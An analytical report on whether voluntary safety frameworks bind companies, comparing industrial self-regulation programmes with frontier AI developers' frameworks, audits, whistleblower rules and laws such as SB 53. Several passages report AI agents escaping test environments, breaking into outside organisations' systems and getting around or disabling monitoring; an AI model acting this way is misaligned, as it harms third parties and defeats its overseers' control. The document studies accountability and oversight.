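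All members of the association had to take part in the programme. They assessed their own progress each year and submitted a report signed by their chief executive, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

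King and Lenox measured conduct with the government's Toxic Release Inventory, to which plants have to report their emissions of listed chemicals. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each of 246 chemicals by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous ones counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a relatively harmless one such as isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit in that year:

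relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A positive score meant that a plant was dirtier than similar plants. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were larger and better-known companies. Members also improved their relative emissions more slowly than non-members, but this result lost statistical significance when King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time. That test could detect an effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 companies. The safest conclusion is that members showed no sign of improving faster.

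The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before while members continued at about their old rate, so the industry total alone could give the programme too much credit. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention towards companies outside it. In an interview with Duke University's student newspaper, Lenox attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

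A shared code could make things worse by hiding the differences between companies. Without one, each company would respond to criticism in its own way, and outsiders could learn about the company from its response. King and Lenox call a shared code a "smoke screen" for this reason. After an accident, a careless member could also cite its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. AI developers with similar frameworks could benefit in the same way.

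King and Lenox did not measure accidents, workers' injuries or dealings with suppliers, which the programme also covered and where members might have improved more. Members might also have reported their emissions more accurately than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier. Still, reducing pollution was a central aim of the programme, and it is hard to call the programme effective if six years of membership had no visible effect on pollution.

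### Programmes with and without outside checks

The United Nations Global Compact is broader still, asking companies of every kind to support ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It expels members that do not submit progress reports, but members can report no progress and remain. *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (Berliner and Prakash, 2014) examined about 3,000 US companies from 2000 to 2010. It found that members did worse than non-members on the more fundamental and costly aspects of human rights and environmental performance, and better only on superficial ones.

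We would expect this result from decoupling. A separate analysis, *The United Nations global compact*, concludes more mildly that the Compact had not yet shown it could produce improvements across the board beyond what members would have done anyway. It recommended changing the programme's rules to give members more reason to keep their promises.

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, is narrower and requires outside auditors to certify each site. Like Responsible Care, it specifies how a company should manage its environmental effects but doesn't limit emissions. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied more than 3,700 US facilities and found that joining improved their compliance with environmental regulations. In a companion paper that year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, they found that certified facilities also reduced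 their emissions more than others. Prakash also worked on the unfavourable study of the Global Compact, so a researcher's bias for or against voluntary rules is unlikely to explain the difference between the two programmes.

Self-regulation in the US nuclear industry was backed by stronger outside pressure. After King and Lenox found little effect from Responsible Care, they compared it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses US nuclear plants. The institute twice disclosed its assessments to the government's nuclear regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. The political scientist Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But the regulator was not the only difference between the institute and Responsible Care. The institute also had far fewer members, and they faced less competition.

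| Programme | Coverage | Who checks | Possible consequence | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, 1990–1996 | Ten principles, over 100 practices | The company itself | Expulsion, never used | Members improved no faster |
| UN Global Compact | Ten principles across four fields | Nobody verifies performance | Expulsion for failing to report | Members worse on costly measures |
| ISO 14001 | Environmental management | Outside auditors | Loss of certification | Better compliance, lower emissions |
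| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Operation of nuclear plants | The industry institute, backed by a regulator | Government shutdown | Judged successful, without a comparable test |

The two programmes with outside checks have better results than the two without, even though they cover fewer subjects. King similarly concludes in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes depend on outside pressure and often use third parties to check compliance. Four programmes are too few to prove this, particularly as researchers measured different outcomes in each. But the comparison does not support the idea that covering more subjects can make up for a lack of checking.

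When King and Lenox's findings on Responsible Care drew attention in 2002, an industry representative told the Duke Chronicle that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a mandatory security programme now included third-party verification. The findings therefore describe the programme's early years and may not apply to its later form.

### Whether companies' choices explain the pattern

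Companies decide which programmes to join, so an audited programme could have better members without improving any of them. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, distinguishes adverse selection, in which bad performers join to benefit from the programme's good name, from moral hazard, in which companies make less effort after joining. An audit could reduce both, but it would change members' behaviour only by reducing moral hazard.

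An invented example shows how strong the effect of selection can be. Suppose an industry has 50 careful plants with two violations a year each and 50 careless plants with six each, and these rates never change. The careless plants need a good reputation more, but they also expect to fail an audit.

| Programme | Careful plants that join | Careless plants that join | Violations per member | Violations per non-member |
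|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without an audit | 20 | 30 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| With an audit | 35 | 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Members look worse than non-members in the first programme and much better in the second, although neither programme has prevented a single violation.

The research on Responsible Care partly avoids this problem because King and Lenox looked at improvement as well as the level of emissions. In their data, dirtier companies generally improved faster the following year, perhaps because they had easier problems to fix. Members started out dirtier, so they should have improved faster than non-members. It is hard to explain by their starting point why they didn't, though they may have been less willing to change in ways the data did not capture.

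Selection is a bigger threat to the favourable results for ISO 14001. A site manager who has already decided to cut pollution may also seek certification, and the site would then improve after joining even if the audit had no effect. Potoski and Prakash used statistical methods to adjust for sites choosing whether to join. These methods depend on assumptions about why sites join, so the results make a real effect more likely but don't prove it as a random trial would.

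Industries also self-select into adopting codes. Nash surveyed the environmental codes of US trade associations and observed that they appeared in industries the public considered untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. Comparing industries with and without codes could therefore make the codes look harmful. King and Lenox avoided this mistake by comparing companies within the chemical industry.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined which companies keep their commitments. They studied US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a history of poor compliance.

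These results suggest that a programme's record depends partly on who joins and partly on outside checks. Poor performers were the least likely to keep their promises. But facilities that had made the same kind of commitment also behaved differently depending on how closely regulators watched them, which selection into the programme cannot easily explain. The finding on threats suggests that different kinds of pressure can have different effects. A company that makes a promise to escape punishment may lose interest in it once the threat has passed, unless someone keeps checking.

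## Which features make a framework bind

ISO 14001 may have had better results than Responsible Care, a broader programme, because it had outside auditors and Responsible Care did not. An outside audit is a binding feature, meaning a part of a framework, or of the law around it, that makes broken commitments visible or attaches consequences to them. An AI developer can also bind itself by specifying in advance exactly what will trigger a response and what that response will be, giving someone the power to stop a release, limiting its ability to revise the framework, and protecting staff who report violations. Governments can add penalties for breaking commitments.

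Stelling and colleagues scored most of these features in the twelve frameworks as they stood in late 2025. The table gives the best score for each feature and the number of companies that reached 50%, the score for addressing a criterion in moderate detail.

| Feature | Best score | Companies at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tolerance that outsiders can verify | Below 25% | 0 |
| Policy to pause if safeguards fall short | 50% | 4 |
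| Procedure for deciding whether to go ahead with a model | 75% | 10 |
| Executive risk officer | 75% (Anthropic) | 1 |
| Risk committee of the board | 90% (OpenAI and Naver) | 2 |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | 1 |
| External audit | 90% (G42) | 3 |
| Freedom for outside testers to report what they find | 0% | 0 |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% (Anthropic and G42) | 4 |

Ten of the twelve companies explained how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model, but few described anyone independent who could challenge that decision or check it afterwards. Some of the highest-scoring companies do not build the most capable models. Stelling and colleagues suggest that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

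### Precise triggers

A precise trigger lets staff and outsiders agree on whether a commitment applies. Critics could show that xAI had broken its limit on model dishonesty because xAI had specified a test and a number. OpenAI and its critics still disagree about whether a commitment applied to GPT-5.3-Codex, partly because nobody has a definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

Ideally, a company would derive its triggers from a risk tolerance, which is the maximum risk it will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, it might accept at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that its models contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people. It could then work out which test results would indicate a risk above that limit. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerance that outsiders could verify, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

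California's SB 53 sets only the severity part of a risk tolerance. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but it sets no maximum probability. One company could therefore accept a hundred times as much risk as another, and both could call their risk acceptable.

The main evidence for precise triggers is that they expose breaches. xAI's numerical threshold did not stop the company from releasing Grok Code Fast 1. A company can also choose a number that is easy to meet, switch to a different test, or define the trigger so narrowly that it seldom applies. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat. If another developer had already released such a model, an equally dangerous one from Meta might not have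 crossed it.

### Responses fixed in advance

By the time a model is ready to sell, the people choosing its safeguards know how much each week of delay will cost. Those people will find it harder to justify cheaper safeguards if the company has already written down what it will do.

Companies are more specific about security than about safeguards against misuse. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, which it describes in nearly three pages, naming particular encryption standards. No company scored above 40% for its safeguards against misuse. OpenAI listed "potential safeguards" for models with High capability without committing to any of them, and Google DeepMind listed measures that its response "may include". Security teams can borrow from decades of practice elsewhere, while safeguards for AI models are newer.

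Promises to pause were also weak. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI shared the top score of 50%, although xAI promised only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". Anthropic and Meta have since dropped or loosened their promises. For loss of control, the median score for planned measures was 6%, because the safeguards have not been invented yet and most companies could only describe research they hoped to do.

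The best evidence that fixed responses work comes from Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's slowdown of Astra, although OpenAI's rule called for a halt.

How firmly a commitment binds a company depends on what the company would have to do immediately once the trigger is met. A company required only to "consider" a pause or "develop" a plan could comply without changing anything.

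### A person who can stop a release

A commitment may be neglected when everyone at a company shares responsibility for it. An officer named as responsible has a personal reason to look for problems, and employees and outsiders know whom to ask when something goes wrong.

Only Anthropic described an executive role of this kind in detail. Its Responsible Scaling Officer approved decisions on training and deployment and made sure the policy had enough resources. Eight companies scored 0%, so the median was also 0%. OpenAI relied on a committee, the Safety Advisory Group, for which Stelling and colleagues gave it 90%. But the company's leaders could make decisions without the group. The board could reverse those decisions, and one of its committees could review them and demand reports. The board's oversight is a stronger check than the group if the board learns about a decision in time.

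An officer also needs some distance from the business. Someone who has spent a year helping to plan a model may be reluctant to conclude that the company can't release it. Banks and other high-risk industries separate the managers who take risks from the risk officers who advise and challenge them. Stelling and colleagues could not tell which role Anthropic's officer had, because the officer and the chief executive made the final decision together.

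There is little evidence that appointing an officer improves conduct by itself. In Kaptein's 2015 survey, ethics offices were only indirectly related to less misconduct. Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that a company can test its models relatively well without naming anyone in its framework. In September 2025, the company replaced the names of three internal councils in the framework with "appropriate governance function", but it still shared the top grade for risk assessment in the 2026 AI Safety Index.

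A company can create the appearance of this feature by giving the title to someone the chief executive can dismiss at will. Requiring the board to approve the dismissal would make it harder to strip the role of its power.

### Outside verification

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which assess whether a company is following its framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company could pass a compliance review even if its framework is too weak to pass an adequacy review.

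Few companies have promised either kind of check. Seven of the twelve, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit, in which employees examine a process they do not run. G42 committed to annual external audits and Anthropic to reviews about once a year. None of the twelve promised to let outside testers write up their findings without interference.

Research in other fields suggests that reviews would improve compliance. Homewood and colleagues cite studies in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and one in which employees told auditors about problems they had not reported to senior managers. The findings on ISO 14001 also suggest this, though selection may explain part of them.

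A recent failure at Anthropic shows what a reviewer might catch. During tests that began in April 2026, three Claude models reached the internet through a misconfigured system and got into the real systems of three organisations. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had the records but discovered the incidents only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led it to search those records. A reviewer might not have found the misconfiguration, but could easily have asked who was reading the records and how soon.

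### Who would do the reviews, and at what cost

Possible reviewers include the four largest accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors, specialist AI auditors and model-testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. There is good reason to hire both an accounting firm, which knows how to run a formal audit, and METR, which would understand the safety tests better. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with METR, which could gain work from such reviews. Homewood and colleagues set out three versions of such a review.

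| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | Accounting firm and a model-testing organisation | Accounting firm and subject experts |
| Evidence | Published policies and organisation charts | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also monitoring systems and code |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
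| If the company is not complying | No delay | Delay some actions until it complies in a few key areas | Delay some actions until it complies in key areas |
| Timing | Occasional | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist version, since a company could fail the review and announce only that it had taken place. The review might still help directors who don't know what their staff are doing.

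The main costs are reviewers' fees, which rise with the length of the review, and the time of managers, lawyers and interviewed employees. Ten reviewers working full-time for eight weeks at $400 an hour each would charge about $1.3 million, or 0.3% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. The leading developers can afford that, but some of the cost is the same for smaller companies.

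Security is a more serious concern, because a reviewer may see details that would help someone steal a model. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce the danger by making reviewers read documents in a secure room and recording which files they open. Banks and cloud providers already set similar terms for auditors.

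A company can also weaken a review by limiting its scope. Anthropic's commitment covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the company had written a safeguards report without judging whether the safeguards worked. A reviewer who depends on the company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. Letting a regulator choose the reviewer would largely solve that problem.

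On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Brinsa reports that they pledged to police themselves, which leaves each company to judge its own compliance. Outside audits could produce comparable evidence of whether companies keep their own commitments, but only if the auditors examine those commitments and publish what they find.

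### Limits on revision

None of these features will constrain a company that can remove a commitment before having to meet it. A framework could require the board or an outside body to approve any weakening, or delay it until after the next major release. Anthropic's 2025 policy required its board to approve changes in consultation with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not give the Trust a veto.

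SB 53 sets a looser limit, giving a large developer that materially changes its framework 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The company could therefore weaken a rule, release a model under the new wording and justify the change four weeks later. Zhu points out that the law does not define a "material modification", which leaves the company to decide whether an edit needs a justification.

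A justification may also omit most of what changed, as the silent revision rate shows. Of the 19 revisions Zhu classified, five came with a redline, six with an itemised list, four with a prose account and four with no explanation. Only the redlines reliably identified more than half of the material changes. Companies also replaced nine files without changing the version number or address, so two readers could hold different documents with the same name.

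No study has tested whether limits on revision improve conduct. Requiring a complete redline would add little work, though, and would let outsiders hold a company to the promises it made when it began work on a model.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can see whether their company skipped a test or overruled its safety staff, and outsiders usually cannot. Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to report such actions, and it may also deter managers who know that someone could report them.

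Anthropic and G42 scored 90% for their promises on whistleblower protection, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Anthropic promised an anonymous reporting channel, protection from retaliation and a route to the board for complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI had a whistleblower policy, but its framework did not rule out retaliation.

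SB 53 adds whistleblower protection, but mainly for employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a serious danger even if the company has broken no law. An engineer on another team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of legal violations. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill. The OpenAI team that noticed unauthorised internet access in May might therefore have lacked this stronger protection.

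Neither Kaptein's survey nor the experiment with 1,005 managers found a direct benefit from reporting channels. But neither study measured the effect of letting an outside authority act on reports, which is the main advantage of a law over a company hotline.

### Penalties in California, the EU and New York

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework, comply with it and report on each new model. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A large developer is one that has annual revenue above $500 million and has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

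The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds, outside assessment, cybersecurity, internal governance and the internal use of models. But *SB 53* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, explains that the law sets no particular standard for any of them. A company could comply on outside assessment by describing a very limited role for outsiders. The law therefore makes frameworks broader without requiring strong commitments.

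The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill. That is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large, which earns about $1.4 million a day. A company that expected to gain more than the fine from an early release could treat it as a cost of doing business. The total could be much larger if a court counted each day or each model as a separate violation, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

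Fines also depend on detecting violations. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030, so the Attorney General relies largely on published documents, whistleblowers and investigations by his own staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with GPT-5.3-Codex, the office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

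The Hugging Face incident exposed another gap in SB 53. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the break-in fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. Developers have to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk. Most types of incident in the law's definition involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

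OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to extend it to models in training and testing. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor models for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This requirement would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, but not an agent that disabled monitoring inside its own company. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protections against models that get around internal controls.

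The EU and New York have taken similar approaches.

| Law | Main duty | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
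| New York's RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed in December 2025, with effect from 1 January 2027 |

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Signatories have to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so they have less freedom to write weak commitments than companies in California. The fines can also be much larger: for a company with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, a fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million, or 300 times the maximum for one violation of SB 53. However, the public may learn less from the EU's system, because signatories have to send their frameworks to a regulator but don't have to publish them.

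### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026) summarises the claims in the full complaint, and none of them is brought under SB 53.

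The complaint focuses on OpenAI's claims that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. Bonta calls these claims misleading. He alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and learned of the attack from Hugging Face. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its internal policies and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

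OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), he points to OpenAI's published technical and independent reports, its stronger safeguards and its new system for identifying misaligned behaviour. He also says the company has engaged constructively with Attorney General Bonta, who accuses it of stonewalling and of answering subpoenas mostly with public material. No court has yet ruled on either account.

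The Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practices, according to *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI*. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities. Four hundred such penalties would equal one maximum fine under SB 53, but the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices and change how it works. For a company of OpenAI's size, a court order to change its testing could matter far more than a fine.

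The lawsuit does not depend on how many risks OpenAI's frameworks covered. The deception claim depends on specific statements about OpenAI's practice, while the unfairness and public nuisance claims could have gone ahead even if OpenAI had published no framework. Unfairness and nuisance laws give companies less reason to keep quiet, because companies can be sued under them whether or not they publish anything.

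Federal regulators may also examine safety claims. A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) spokesperson confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. Brinsa reports that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, and that the agency has not said which products it is examining or what legal theory it might use. Under the FTC's deception rules, a company needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Telling a business customer that agents run in "isolated" environments could be such a claim.

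The FTC also plans to ask METR for information, but companies may let outside evaluators see less if they expect regulators to collect the evaluators' files.

### Promising less once promises are enforceable

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. The developer in the earlier example, which has 40 commitments and keeps each with a probability of 95%, can expect two breaches. These could cost it $2 million if the state discovered both and imposed the maximum fine under SB 53. If it cut its framework to five commitments, the expected cost would fall to $250,000 without any improvement in its conduct. The fines are small for such a company, but lawsuits and bad publicity would strengthen the incentive.

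A company can get much of the same protection by putting its legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic did this in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, by publishing its Frontier Compliance Framework. That document covers the risks the law requires it to address, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic said it wanted the voluntary policy to reflect its view of what best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from legal requirements.

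That argument is reasonable, because a company that faced a fine for missing any target might publish only targets it was sure to meet. But the arrangement also means that California cannot enforce most of Anthropic's most demanding commitments. OpenAI has a similar arrangement, with its own separate document for regulators.

The wording of Anthropic's compliance document suggests that the law is influencing what the company promises. Zhu found that the document's commitment to explain material updates within 30 days closely follows the wording of SB 53. Anthropic had published full redlines for its voluntary policy, which is more than the law requires. For the compliance document, it published a list of changes across four versions but withdrew the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list against them.

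The commitment to pause that Anthropic dropped two months later was in its voluntary policy, and Anthropic gave competition from other developers as its main reason for dropping it. The timing therefore doesn't show that SB 53 caused the change. SB 53 does still affect the voluntary policy, because it forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic could get into legal trouble for falsely claiming to have followed the policy, and it would be much safer legally if it admitted that it had not.

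Legislators can limit the incentive to promise too little by setting minimum requirements that apply whatever a company promises. The EU's Code does some of this by specifying what a framework must contain. Buyers and insurers could also ask for commitments in contracts, which would make it costly to promise too little.

### Whether rigid rules age badly

The main objection to binding features is that AI changes too quickly for fixed rules. A threshold that made sense in 2025 may measure the wrong thing in 2027, and a company bound by it could waste effort or stop useful work. xAI's dishonesty limit was precise but had little to do with catastrophic risk. The Frontier Model Forum adds that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a careful company if its competitors accept more risk.

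Stelling and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think flexible wording may suit a framework meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks. Such wording works much less well when regulators and the public want to hold the company to account, because they cannot predict what the company will do or show that it has failed to do it.

The objection is strongest against rules that require technical forecasts, such as which test will reveal a dangerous model in two years. It is much weaker against rules about who makes decisions and who checks them, because a company can appoint a risk officer, protect whistleblowers or publish a redline without predicting its next model's abilities. A company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%, so companies could fill much of the governance gap by adopting practices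 that already exist. A company that did the same for risk analysis, which depends more on unsettled science, would score only 39%.

Technical rules can also be firm without being permanent. A company could set a numerical limit for each new model, have an outside expert approve any change to the test, and bar itself from loosening the limit while that model is under review. It could then correct a bad rule for the next model without changing the rule for the model it currently wants to sell.

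Karnofsky's experience at Anthropic raises a harder objection. He found that a rule nobody could meet created pressure to conclude that a model was safe, and stricter enforcement would increase that pressure. An outside reviewer could resist it better than the company's own staff, but only with access to the evidence and no stake in the release. A legislator who made frameworks enforceable without arranging for such reviewers could therefore improve compliance on paper while making risk assessments less honest.
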